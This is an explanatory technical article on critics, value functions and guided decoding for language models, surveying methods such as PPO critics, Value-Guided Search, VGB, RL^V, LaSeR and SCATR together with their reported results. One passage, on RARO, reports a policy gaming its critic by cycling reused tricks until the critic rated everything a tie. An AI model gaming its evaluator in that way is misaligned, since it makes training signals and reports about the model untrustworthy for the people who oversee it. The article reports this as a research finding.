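The repair trains the critic at only three or four widely spaced points in each answer. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 37.60% with ordinary PPO to 45.57%. Using three randomly placed points also limits the penalty to three predictions but gave only 36.59%, so spacing and coverage seem to matter more than the number of points.

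A critic whose predictions barely change within an answer could still rank finished answers well, since reranking only needs differences between answers. In Li, Yan and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary PPO critic got better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones as its predictions flattened. But that test pooled answers to different problems, so recognising easy problems would also have raised the score.

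In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how well a critic chooses. They sampled several possible next segments of a solution, estimated each segment's true value by running many continuations, and recorded how often the critic gave its highest score to the best segment. They compared an ordinary critic, which already used VC-PPO's repairs, with a generative critic, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10.

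| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Both critics beat chance, but even the generative one failed to pick the best of eight segments two-thirds of the time. The table also doesn't show how much worse the chosen segments were, and a segment with a fatal mistake could ruin the solution, whereas a close second would do little harm.

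The ordinary critic's prediction error stayed about the same from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, while the generative critic's error fell with size. Shan and colleagues argue that some values require step-by-step computation that a network cannot do in a single pass. The theory concerns worst cases, so it doesn't prove that ordinary mathematics problems require such computation, but the experiments suggest that they do.

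Shan and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter critic trained on the policy's own results estimated the policy's chance of success more accurately than GPT-5, a much more capable model than the policy. The critic's mean squared error was 0.051, compared with 0.129 for GPT-5. A strong model may recognise a good solution and still misjudge whether a weaker model will finish it. This advantage of a policy-specific critic largely disappears for completed answers, because there are no later steps to predict.

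Each round of training with the generative critic takes about 2.1 times as much compute as standard PPO. In reranking, the critic would have to write a separate assessment of every candidate, which removes much of the appeal of using a critic to score answers with little compute.

Critics are also being used again with very large models. *S3AC* (2026) trains a critic alongside policies of up to 397 billion parameters and uses the critic's values to help select training prompts. Critics are better suited to this task than to reranking, because it depends on knowing which problems are hard, which is what critics learn most easily.

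### Training that leaves no critic

Models trained with GRPO have no critic to reuse, because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group and gives every token in the answer the same advantage. If two of four answers are correct, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives each token in the correct answers an advantage of +1 and each token in the incorrect ones −1. RLOO, a similar method, compares each answer's reward with the average of the others.

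In Shan and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary critic brought little benefit to justify training it. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 50.39% with VC-PPO, which uses such a critic, compared with 50.22% for GRPO and 49.93% for RLOO, which use none. With the generative critic, it was 51.90%.

VinePPO also trains without a critic. It estimates the value of steps from fresh continuations, which ranked steps well but can't replace a critic for reranking finished answers. A finished answer has nothing left to continue, so its estimated value would be its reward. In mathematics, calculating that reward requires the correct answer, which is available in training but not for a new question.

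In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) argue that developers who plan to choose among many answers should prepare for it during training. Their method trains the policy to judge its solutions as well as write them. Developers with a finished model can instead freeze it and fit a new value function to its outputs.

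## Guiding a language model's text with value estimates as it is written

A value function fitted to a frozen model can also score unfinished text, so a program can use it to steer an answer as the model writes it. This method, called guided decoding, can find texts that best-of-N would almost never sample. Suppose a good answer needs 20 correct choices in a row, and the policy gets each one right half the time. About one answer in a million gets all 20 right. With a perfect value function, a program could resample each choice until it was correct, which would take about 40 sampled choices in total. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) shows that with exact values, this reduction in sampling can grow exponentially with the length of the text. It also shows how quickly learned values can lose that advantage.

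### The target distribution

A program that always took the highest-valued token would ignore the policy's sense of what reads naturally. Most methods therefore compromise. They look for next-token probabilities q that maximise

(average of Q(s,a) under q) − β × KL(q, π)

where β, as in PPO, sets the penalty for drifting from the policy π. Let Z be the sum of π(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β) over all tokens, and define

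π*(a|s) = π(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Z

Substituting π* turns the quantity to be maximized into β log Z − β × KL(q, π*). The first term doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals π*. So the best choice is π*, which is the policy's own probability times exp(Q/β), renormalized.

For an invented example, take a model that is continuing "The film was ..." and a critic that estimates the chance of a positive review after each word:

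| Next word | Policy's probability | Value | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 60% | 0.1 | 47% | 13% | 0.2% |
| fine | 30% | 0.5 | 35% | 33% | 5% |
| superb | 10% | 0.9 | 18% | 54% | 95% |

With β = 0.25, the three weights are 0.6 × e^0.4 ≈ 0.90, 0.3 × e^2 ≈ 2.22 and 0.1 × e^3.6 ≈ 3.66. Dividing each by their sum, 6.77, gives the probabilities in the table. Guidance raises the chance of a positive review from 30% to 66%.

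Over a whole text y with final reward r, the corresponding target is π(y) exp(r/β), renormalized. As Rohatgi and colleagues explain, reaching it exactly one token at a time requires Q to be β log W, where W is the average of exp(r/β) over the policy's continuations. Many systems use the ordinary expected return as an approximation, but the two can rank tokens differently when outcomes vary. With β = 0.25, a token whose continuations always earn 0.5 has a W of about 7.4, while one whose continuations earn 0 or 1 with equal probability has a W of about 27.8. Their expected returns are equal, but the exact target weights the second token almost four times as heavily.

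The formula is simpler when the goal is to sample only texts that pass a yes-or-no test. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), for instance, defines V as the probability that the policy's finished response will be safe. Multiplying each token's probability by the value of V after that token, then renormalizing, gives exactly the policy's distribution over safe responses. In the film example, this rule would choose "dull" 20% of the time, "fine" 50% and "superb" 30%.

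### Tokens, blocks and trees

Programs differ in how much text they generate before consulting the critic.

| Method | What the critic scores | When | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token reweighting | Each of the likeliest next tokens | At every token | Many critic calls |
| Block-by-block selection | Several sampled continuations | At the end of each block | Writing text that is then discarded |
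| Tree search | Unfinished texts at several depths | Repeatedly, before committing to a step | Many calls to both networks |

For a 1,000-token answer, reweighting the 20 most likely tokens at each step takes 20,000 scores. Block selection, choosing among eight continuations every 100 tokens, takes 80 scores, but the policy has to write 8,000 tokens. A tree search like PPO-MCTS, with 50 rounds per token, could need 50,000 evaluations. Block selection also keeps the highest-scoring continuation, whereas the target formula samples in proportion to a weight.

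In *AlphaMath Almost Zero*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared several of these strategies using the policy's own critic, a value head on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that outputs a number from −1 (wrong) to 1 (right). Training began with about 15,000 problems and their final answers, but no worked solutions. In each of three rounds, a tree search generated solutions, the policy learned to imitate the correct ones, and the value head learned from the search's estimates for both correct and incorrect ones.

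On the MATH benchmark, the trained system produced these results:

| Strategy | Accuracy | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's likeliest text | 53.6% | 1.6 |
| Majority vote among five solutions | 61.8% | 2.9 |
| Five candidates per step, keep the best one | 62.8% | 3.1 |
| Five candidates for each of three partial solutions, keep the best three | 66.3% | 2.3 |
| Tree search, 40 rounds | 64.0% | 10.1 |

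Tree search took more than three times as long as keeping the best of five steps and was about one percentage point more accurate. Keeping three partial solutions was faster and more accurate than tree search, partly because the resulting solutions had fewer steps. With five candidates, guidance beat an ordinary vote, which doesn't use a critic, by only one percentage point. The critic also gave some incorrect solutions values close to 1. A larger search won't reliably reject such solutions, because the same critic also scores the finished answers at test time.

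### How small errors accumulate

If every value estimate is within ε of the truth, each token's weight exp(Q/β) can be wrong by a factor of up to exp(ε/β). The sum used for renormalizing can be wrong by the same factor in the opposite direction. Each token's probability can therefore be wrong by a factor of up to

exp(2ε/β)

Over T tokens, these factors can multiply to exp(2εT/β). With β = 0.25 and ε = 0.01, one step changes a probability by at most about 8%, but 100 steps could make a particular text about 3,000 times too likely or too unlikely. Lowering β strengthens the guidance and amplifies the errors in the same way.

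This is the worst case, and errors in different directions partly cancel. But Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example in which small errors still ruin the result. The policy writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the goal is to sample evenly from the legal strings, which are those without a c. The critic is exact, except that it overrates every legal string ending in a by a small percentage. If it overrates them by 10%, guidance picks a about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. That adds two or three extra a's to a string of 100 letters, which is hard to notice, but about 238 to a string of 10,000. The longer string's count is almost five standard deviations above the correct average, so guided strings of that length hardly overlap with typical strings from the target. Every string is still legal, so a test that only looked for the letter c would not detect the error.

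Errors don't accumulate in this way if the estimate of W for each unfinished text equals the average of the estimates for its possible next tokens, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The denominator at each step then cancels the numerator from the step before, leaving only the first and last estimates, so the total error doesn't grow with length. Training a critic by regression doesn't guarantee that it meets this condition. Some value functions meet it because of their mathematical form, and Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this is why they seem to guide individual tokens better.

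Using the critic less often also limits accumulation. For a solution of 16,384 tokens, a program makes 16,384 choices if it reweights every token, but only four if it selects blocks of 4,096 tokens.

### Value-Guided Search

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that blocks of this size worked best. Their policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and their critic was a separate network of the same size.

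The critic's training data began with 14 solutions to each of about 50,000 mathematics problems, written by models of four sizes. The smallest model, which was the policy, then wrote a new ending from each of four random points in every solution. Removing the roughly 10% of problems that the policy never solved left 2.5 million completions for about 45,000 problems. The critic learned to predict, at every token of a completion, whether it would end up correct, incorrect or unfinished. Because the policy wrote every ending, the critic estimates its chance of success, even from positions in other models' solutions that the policy would rarely reach alone.

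*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) objects to training of this kind because it scores each unfinished text by one observed ending, although the value is an average over all possible endings. The paper proposes matching only the combined estimate for the whole answer to the reward. However, ordinary regression converges to the average with enough data, and constraining the combined estimate does not determine the individual values, since estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 satisfy the constraint as well as two estimates of 0.5.

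With a budget of N attempts, Value-Guided Search works as follows:

1. The policy writes N blocks of up to 4,096 tokens.
2. The critic scores each block, and the program keeps the best half.
3. The policy writes two continuations of each survivor, and the program repeats the selection until every solution is finished.
4. The solutions vote on the answer, each with a weight equal to its final score.

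For larger budgets, the program runs several smaller searches in parallel and combines their votes. Wang and colleagues tested the method on 120 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT, two American high-school competitions.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 19.4% |
| Majority vote among 256 attempts | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by the critic's final scores | 43.2% |
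| Value-Guided Search with a weighted vote | 45.7% |
| Perfect choice among 256 attempts | 63.9% |

The preprint's abstract attributes the 45.7% to 64 generations, but its results table and main text give 256. The abstract Wang and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference omits the figure.

Most of the improvement over a single attempt came from voting, which requires no critic. Using the critic to weight the votes added 3.5 points, and using it to guide the search added another 2.5. The last gain is small compared with the variation between runs, but a control experiment supports it: accuracy was lower across the budgets tested when the program picked blocks at random and used the critic only for the final vote. Three external scorers guided the same search less well, with average accuracies between 40.2% and 42.3%.

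Searching clearly helped only when the program chose its answer by a final vote, not when it returned the single highest-scoring solution. One overrated solution can get the top score, but a wrong answer usually needs several solutions to win a vote. The selection during the search is also mild. Keeping half the blocks can at most double any continuation's expected share, so four rounds can increase it at most 16-fold.

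Smaller blocks lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that using an imperfect critic too often lets errors cascade, which agrees with the calculation above. Some of the benefit may have come from avoiding unfinished solutions. Without guidance, up to half of the policy's attempts reached the length limit, and guided solutions were 12% shorter on average.

The critic helped less when the policy it guided differed more from the policy it had learned from. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, guidance scored 56.4% and a majority vote scored 50.5%. With a 14-billion-parameter policy, guidance scored 61.0% and the vote 59.6%, and on the 2025 AIME guidance did worse than the vote, scoring 59.6% compared with 67.0%.

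Wang and colleagues emphasise that their small guided policy matched OpenAI's o3-mini, which averaged 41.0%, but their policy had 256 attempts and o3-mini had one. In the same table, the newer o4-mini reached 69.8% in a single attempt. High-school competitions no longer challenge the strongest models, so the study remains interesting mainly for its comparison of methods applied to the same policy.

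*KARL* (2026) describes a similar method for agents that search for information. Each time the agent writes a query, a summary or a final answer, the system samples several candidates and keeps the one its critic scores highest. The critic is a separate 4-billion-parameter model trained on the agent's attempts. Its training loss counts only tokens that the agent wrote, not text such as search results.

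### A critic that learned from unguided text

As in the column of cells, a critic fitted to the plain policy can be wrong about the rewards earned when a program keeps choosing among the policy's outputs. In guided text, this error can even favour the worse option. Suppose a text can begin in two equally likely ways. After opening A, every continuation earns 0.5. After opening B, the policy earns 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The critic values B at 0.2, so guidance with β = 0.25 picks A 77% of the time. But if guidance continued after B, the average reward there would rise to about 0.93. The critic's estimate leaves out this improvement because it was fitted to text written without guidance.

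Refitting the critic to guided text corrects this. The new critic values B at 0.93, and guidance then picks B 85% of the time. This is above the exact target of 61%, because the rewards of guided text don't include the cost of departing from the policy. The exact quantity W avoids both problems in theory, since its definition involves only the unguided policy. But W can depend heavily on rare successes that a modest sample may miss, and guided text will still include cases where the critic had little training data.

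*Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025; also titled *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*) refits a separate 1-billion-parameter critic in rounds, leaving the policy and reward model unchanged. In the first round, the policy writes four answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the critic learns to predict each answer's score from every unfinished version of it. In later rounds, the policy writes the answers with the critic guiding it.

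On a dialogue task, the average reward was 2.82 after one round, about 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three. For summarization, the unguided policy averaged 3.2, one round raised this to 4.25, and refitting the critic raised it to 4.3. Most of the summarization gain came from adding a critic, and refitting it soon brought diminishing returns. These rewards come from the same reward model that trained the critic, so they could partly reflect the reward model's mistakes. GPT-4, as a separate judge, preferred the guided dialogue to the unguided policy's in 77.5% of comparisons, and preferred dialogue from DPO, a common method that retrains the policy, in 72.5%.

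A closer match between critic and policy did not always give better results. Liu, Li and colleagues fitted one critic to a safety-trained Llama model and another to a version with its safeguards removed, then tested both on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The safety-trained model responded safely 96.1% of the time with its own critic and 97.5% with the other model's critic. That difference is tiny for a test with 200 prompts, but the unsafeguarded model's critic also did better on its own model, by 86.2% to 81.0%. The researchers suspect that the unsafeguarded model's more varied responses made better training data, which is plausible because a critic that has seen few harmful answers has had little chance to learn what leads to them.

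*Aligning Frozen LLMs by Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the old critics instead of replacing them. Its method, Iterative Reweight-then-Optimize (IRO), trains a new small critic in each round on text guided by the earlier ones. Once trained, the system adds up all the critics' scores, each divided by its own β. The scores are added because each round applies the target formula again, multiplying the previous round's probabilities by another exponential. The critics are separate from the policy, and training them doesn't require access to its weights.

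Zhang and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred the system's answers to GPT-4's, correcting for length. Across all rounds, the rate rose from 30.7% to 43.8% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and from 43.1% to 49.8% for one with 70 billion. However, each additional round adds another critic that must run while the text is being written.

A critic might also adapt without refitting. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) trains critics that read other attempts at the same prompt, along with their rewards, before estimating the value of a new attempt. These examples show the critic what the reward favours and how the current policy tends to reason, and they make its estimates much more accurate. In principle, examples of guided text could also show the critic how the guided program behaves. But the method needs rewards for its examples, which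 are easy to get in training and often impossible to get for a new question.

### Erasing tokens at random

All the methods so far keep building on the tokens or blocks they have accepted, even when later estimates suggest that one was a mistake. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which this makes guidance fail. A policy writes random 0s and 1s, and the reward is the proportion of 1s. At the guidance strength they consider, the target contains about 73% 1s. The critic's estimates are correct but arrive one step late, so the score after each new digit reflects only the digits before it. A 0 and a 1 therefore always receive the same score, and guidance has no effect.

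Their remedy, VGB, can go backwards. The program treats unfinished texts as points on a branching tree and wanders between them. At each step, it stays where it is with probability ½. Otherwise it chooses a move at random, using these weights:

- W(s) for erasing the last token of the current text s
- π(a|s) × W(s,a) for adding token a

In the example with the late critic, the critic doesn't distinguish a 0 from a 1 until one step after VGB writes it. When VGB moves, it erases a 0 about 65% of the time and a 1 about 41% of the time, so the 1s tend to remain.

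The method tolerates errors in the critic's values for unfinished texts. The link between any text and its one-token extension can be given a weight equal to the policy's probability of the longer text times the critic's W for it. The two rules above are then equivalent to following links in proportion to their weights. Such random walks are known to spend time at each point, in the long run, in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished text has only one link, back to its shorter version, so its share of the time depends only on the policy's probability and its own W. If a checker or reward function supplies the true W for finished texts, they appear in exactly the right proportions. Errors in the values of unfinished texts only affect how long the program takes to reach those proportions.

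Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if each intermediate estimate is within a constant factor of the truth, the number of steps needed for a text of H tokens grows roughly as H², with a further factor of H for restarts. The restarts are needed because many walks stop at an unfinished text. A modified version removes the extra factor, but even H² is a million for a 1,000-token text, before counting constants, so the method looks more practical when each step adds a block of tokens.

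When the true score of a finished text is unavailable, no method of this kind can recover the exact target. VGB then has a weaker guarantee, which also allows for occasional large errors. Typical texts from the target still have a reasonable chance of appearing, and that chance shrinks in proportion to the length of the text, not exponentially. The guarantee requires the critic's estimates to be accurate, on average, over texts from the *target* distribution. Most critics learn to minimise squared error, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a small average squared error in Q is not enough for any efficient method to guarantee useful results.

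The experiments were small. The critics were small separate networks trained on the policy's continuations, and some of them took the policy's internal activations as input. On a task of completing strings of brackets, none of the block-selection settings tested beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB came closer to the correct mix of lengths than token-by-token guidance did (an error of about 70 versus 92), but the two methods were nearly equal on two other measures. To save time, the VGB implementation stopped at the first finished text it reached, which the proofs don't cover. Even with this shortcut, VGB generally needed more computation than the simpler methods.

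## Scores read from the model itself: built-in verifiers, hidden states and confidence

All the methods of guiding text need a value function, but most language models no longer come with one. A model without one can still score its own finished answers. Developers can train it to judge them, fit a small scorer to its internal activations, or use the probabilities it already computes. Training a judge or fitting a scorer requires labels showing which past answers were correct, so the resulting score is close to a value estimate. Raw probabilities are much further from one because they don't use such labels.

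### Training the policy to judge its own answers

Reinforcement learning on mathematics already produces thousands of solutions labelled correct or incorrect. Sareen and colleagues use them a second time. Their method, RL^V, shows each solution to the model that wrote it, asks whether the solution is correct, and trains the model to reply "Yes" or "No" accurately. The full objective is

J = J_RL + λ × (average log-probability of the right reply)

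where J_RL is the ordinary training objective and λ sets the weight on judging. The training data contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. At test time, a solution's score is the probability of "Yes", which estimates the same thing as a critic's value for the completed text.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for three hours on four GPUs and gave the comparison models the same amount of time. With 512 solutions per problem, RL^V was 4% more accurate on a standard mathematics test than a model that had never practised judging but scored its solutions with the same question. On graduate-level physics questions, the gap was more than 10%. (The abstract's figure of over 20% for mathematics is hard to square with the direct comparison.)

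Learning to judge can make the model worse at solving problems. With GRPO, raising λ increased the accuracy of the model's judgements from about 50% (chance) to about 80%, but reduced the accuracy of its solutions from about 54% to 35%. With a training method similar to RLOO, judging improved just as much, and solving was best at an intermediate λ of about 1. Adding a separate output layer for the judgements gave worse results on both tasks.

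Sareen and colleagues also tried reranking with an ordinary PPO critic. Averaging its predictions over the whole solution worked better than using only the last one, which is consistent with the suspicion that an untrained final prediction made Liu and colleagues' reranking worse. The critic was still less effective than RL^V.

### A score from one extra token

RL^V has to process a question after every solution. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, reduce this to a single token. When the model finishes a solution, their program checks how much probability it gives to one particular next token, a special symbol that ordinary text never contains. The score is

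score = β × [log π(z | x, y) − c]

where x is the problem, y the solution, z the special symbol and c the average log-probability of z under the original model. For the 7-billion-parameter models, β is 0.1 and c is −23. If z keeps its original probability of about one in 10 billion, the score is 0. If its probability rises to about two in a million, the score is 1. Anything above 0.5 counts as a verdict of "correct".

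Training adds one term to the usual loss, the squared gap between this score and the true reward of 0 or 1. The formula itself comes from the target distribution used in guided decoding. Rearranging that distribution shows that a policy trained to the optimum would satisfy

r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z

where π₀ is the original model. In theory, then, one could rank whole solutions by how much more likely training had made them, since Z is the same for every solution to a given problem. But Yang and colleagues point out that the size of this log-ratio grows with length, and wrong solutions tend to be longer than correct ones, so the ranking is unreliable. A one-token verdict removes the length problem. And because the original model almost never writes z, Z is about 1.000002 and the last term disappears.

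The symbol's probability stays tiny even after a correct solution, so learning to judge barely changes what the model writes. Average problem-solving accuracy rose for all three models tested, by 0.5 to 2 percentage points.

To measure judging, the researchers took the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on correct solutions and one on incorrect ones:

| Model | Prompted to judge, no training | LaSeR | External reward model, 72 billion parameters |
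|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 51.0 | 72.5 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 38.8 | 77.6 | 76.8 |

Matching a separate model ten times the size with one extra token is impressive. However, these figures pool solutions to different problems, so a scorer could do well just by recognising which problems are hard, as PPO critics often do. Weighting votes by the LaSeR score improved on unweighted votes in two mathematics tests, which is better evidence that the score can help choose among answers to the same problem.

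The scores were less accurate outside mathematics, at 65 to 70 on the same measure during training on general questions. Correct and incorrect answers received overlapping scores, especially on the hardest questions. This may be partly because a small language model labeled the general answers as correct or incorrect, and LaSeR would have learned its mistakes. In mathematics, a program labeled each answer by comparing it with a known solution.

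### A critic trained to spot the expert

Some tasks, such as writing poetry, have no checker. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, present RARO, a method that trains on expert answers instead. One set of weights serves as both policy and critic. The policy answers a question that an expert has also answered. The critic reads both answers, reasons in writing, and either says which one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy earns 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. Both earn a partial reward for a tie (on mathematics, 0.55 for the critic and 0.6 for the policy).

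With this arrangement, the policy can learn to exploit the critic. In an early version, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks, reusing each one after the critic had forgotten it, until the critic rated everything a tie. Cai and colleagues prevented this by drawing half of the critic's training data from a store of all past answers.

After training, the critic can choose among candidates by running a knockout tournament. It compares the two candidates in each match four times, and the winner advances. A tournament of 16 candidates takes 15 matches and 60 written comparisons, so this score requires by far the most computation of those discussed here.

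| Task and model size | One answer | Tournament winner |
|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles, 1.5 billion | 54.4% | 75.0% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 41.6% | 53.6% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 57.8% | 68.4% |
| Poetry, 1.5 billion (score out of 100) | 67.8 | 67.7 |
| Poetry, 7 billion (score out of 100) | 77.3 | 79.2 |

The tournament helped most on the number puzzles, which involve combining four numbers to make 24 and can be checked with simple arithmetic. It made little difference on poetry, the kind of task RARO was designed for. One possible reason is that another language model, GPT-5, graded the poems and may have used different criteria from the critic's.

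The critic was also trained for a different task, telling an expert's answer from the policy's. In the tournament the policy writes both answers, so any clue that only identifies experts, such as their style, is useless. In training, the critic declared a tie in about 70% of cases. In the tournament, the first answer in a pair advances only if it gets at least three of the four votes. Otherwise the second advances, so the choice in an undecided match is effectively random.

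Knockouts also often eliminate the correct answer when few candidates are correct. If only one of 16 candidates is correct and the critic has an 80% chance of picking it in each match, that candidate wins all four rounds with probability 0.8^4, or about 41%.

### Reading the hidden state

RL^V, LaSeR and RARO all change how developers train the policy. Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *SCATR*, start with a finished model and leave it alone. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. SCATR takes the hidden state h of the answer's last token from the second-to-last layer and passes it through a small network. With two hidden layers, the score is

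score = σ(W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ h)))

where the W's are learned weights, φ replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The small network learns to predict whether the answer is correct. In effect, SCATR is a value head fitted to a frozen policy, but only for finished answers.

The scorer needs little training data. The researchers generated 16 answers to each problem in one collection, labelled them automatically, trained the scorer on them, and tested it on a different collection of the same kind. For instance, they trained it on the 164 programming problems in HumanEval and tested it on 1,000 from KodCode. Training took between half a minute and six and a half minutes, not counting the time to generate the answers. Scoring one answer took about 0.2 milliseconds, compared with 25 to 190 milliseconds for an external reward model with 1.5 billion parameters.

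These are some of the results for choosing among 16 answers:

| Model and test | Confidence | SCATR | External reward model | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, KodCode | 83.8% | 86.8% | 82.5% | 94.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B, KodCode | 27.0% | 33.1% | 29.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME | 33.3% | 42.4% | 37.8% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME | 52.2% | 48.9% | 41.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME | 93.3% | 89.8% | 92.2% | 97.8% |

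The confidence column shows the best of several formulas based on the model's token probabilities, picked separately for each row, which favors confidence in the comparison. Even so, SCATR did better in all eight programming comparisons, though some margins were smaller than the variation between runs. On AIME, SCATR did worse than confidence for two of the three models. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so gaps of this size in either direction amount to a few problems.

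Fine-tuning the whole model as a judge gave similar accuracy to SCATR, despite training thousands of times as many parameters. A perfect choice among OLMo's outputs would have solved twice as many KodCode problems as either method. More elaborate scorers that read several layers or the last ten tokens didn't consistently help, so the scorer's size is probably not what limits SCATR.

SCATR succeeded, but Sareen and colleagues found that a separate output layer judged badly. A likely reason for the difference is that they trained their layer while the policy was still changing, whereas SCATR fits its scorer to a fixed model. SCATR's main practical restriction is that it needs access to hidden states. Companies that offer a model only as an online service don't usually reveal these, so their customers can't use SCATR.

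### Asking the model without training it

The simplest alternative is to ask. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed language models a question together with one of their own answers, and asked whether the answer was true. The score was the probability of the reply "True":

score = π("True" | question, answer)

Large models did this fairly well, particularly when they could see several of their other answers to the same question first.

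RL^V and LaSeR build on this idea, and their untrained baselines show how poorly it can work for small models. In Sareen and colleagues' experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was about as accurate as chance at judging its own solutions before it was trained to do so. Using those judgements for best-of-N selection on AIME problems gave much worse results than a majority vote.

### Why likelihood is not value

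The probability of the answer itself takes even less compute to obtain, because the model already calculates it while writing. But that probability measures how often the model would write the text, so a mistake the model often makes also gets a high probability.

Consider a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Suppose a model responds as follows:

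| Response | Probability of each text | Total probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The ball costs 10 cents." | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 15 different derivations of 5 cents | 3% | 45% | 1 |
| Many other wrong answers | under 1% | 25% | 0 |

Suppose the most likely output is wrong and ten times as likely as any correct derivation. Ranking by likelihood will pick it whenever it is among the candidates. To avoid this error, a value estimate only has to predict a reward of 1 for the correct derivations and 0 for the wrong answer.

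Training the model to be correct reduces the problem without removing it. Taking logarithms of the target distribution gives

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

so even after ideal training, a text's likelihood combines its reward with how common it was to begin with. If the original model wrote a mistake 50% of the time and the correct answer 1% of the time, then with β = 0.5 the mistake is still nearly seven times as likely after training.

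Likelihood also favours short answers, because every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.80 has a log-probability of about −22. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.85 scores lower, at about −33, despite its more probable tokens. Averaging the log-probability over tokens fixes this, but common mistakes can still score highly.

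### Confidence

Self-certainty, which Zhewei Kang, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song proposed in 2025, measures how concentrated the model's predictions are. If the vocabulary contains V tokens and p_j is the probability of token j at some position, the self-certainty there is

−(1/V) × (sum over all j of log(V × p_j))

The answer's score is the average over all positions. It is zero when the model assigns every token equal probability and rises as the probability concentrates on a few tokens. Computing the score requires no training.

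Shyamal and colleagues tested a close relative that uses only the k likeliest tokens, with k = 10 in their experiments:

C = −(1/k) × (sum over the top k of log p_j)

With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 3.1, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give about 1.1. Neither formula depends on which token the model generated, so both differ from likelihood. But they share its main weakness, because a model can assign high confidence to a mistake, such as a memorised answer of "10 cents".

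Shyamal and colleagues tried averaging confidence over the whole answer, over its last 2,048 tokens and over its least confident stretches. They also tried replacing C with other measures of uncertainty, such as the gap between the two likeliest tokens. Selecting answers by most of these scores worked little better than picking at random. The AIME results show that confidence is sometimes informative, but it would be hard to know in advance which formula to trust.

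### Subtracting what was already likely

*REAR* offers a partial remedy for the problem with likelihood. It applies when a user has stated a preference. If a response's log-probability is L₁ with that preference in the prompt and L₀ without it, the score is

score = (1 − λ)L₀ + λL₁ = L₁ + (λ − 1)(L₁ − L₀)

The paper's default λ is 20, so the score depends mostly on how much more likely the preference makes the response. Suppose a user wants enjoyable ways to study mathematics but dislikes games. A suggestion involving games has L₀ = −40 and L₁ = −42, while a suggestion to join a study group has L₀ = −47 and L₁ = −45. The games suggestion has the higher ordinary likelihood even with the preference in the prompt. REAR ranks the study group higher, with a score of −45 + 38 = −7 compared with −42 − 38 = −80 for the games.

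On a test of following explicitly stated preferences, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.0 with ordinary decoding, 69.0 when it judged 16 of its own responses, and 74.1 when REAR chose among 16. REAR also beat an external reward model of similar size on three of four tasks. On a broader test with detailed instructions for each prompt, REAR raised the score only from 75.3 to 76.3.

The paper derives its score by treating the model as the optimal policy for a hidden reward, part of which reflects the preference. But every policy is optimal for some reward, such as its own log-probability, so the derivation can't show that the hidden reward matches what the user wants. If the model misunderstands a preference, REAR will amplify the misunderstanding. The evidence for the method is therefore its test results, which improved as λ increased and then declined when λ became too large.

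### Counting answers instead of scoring them

Majority voting needs no score. The program samples N answers, discards any without a readable result, and returns the most common result. In the bat-and-ball example, it would almost certainly return 5 cents given enough samples, because the 15 derivations of that answer have a combined probability of 45%, against 30% for the tempting answer. Choosing by likelihood fails in this example because it compares each text separately.

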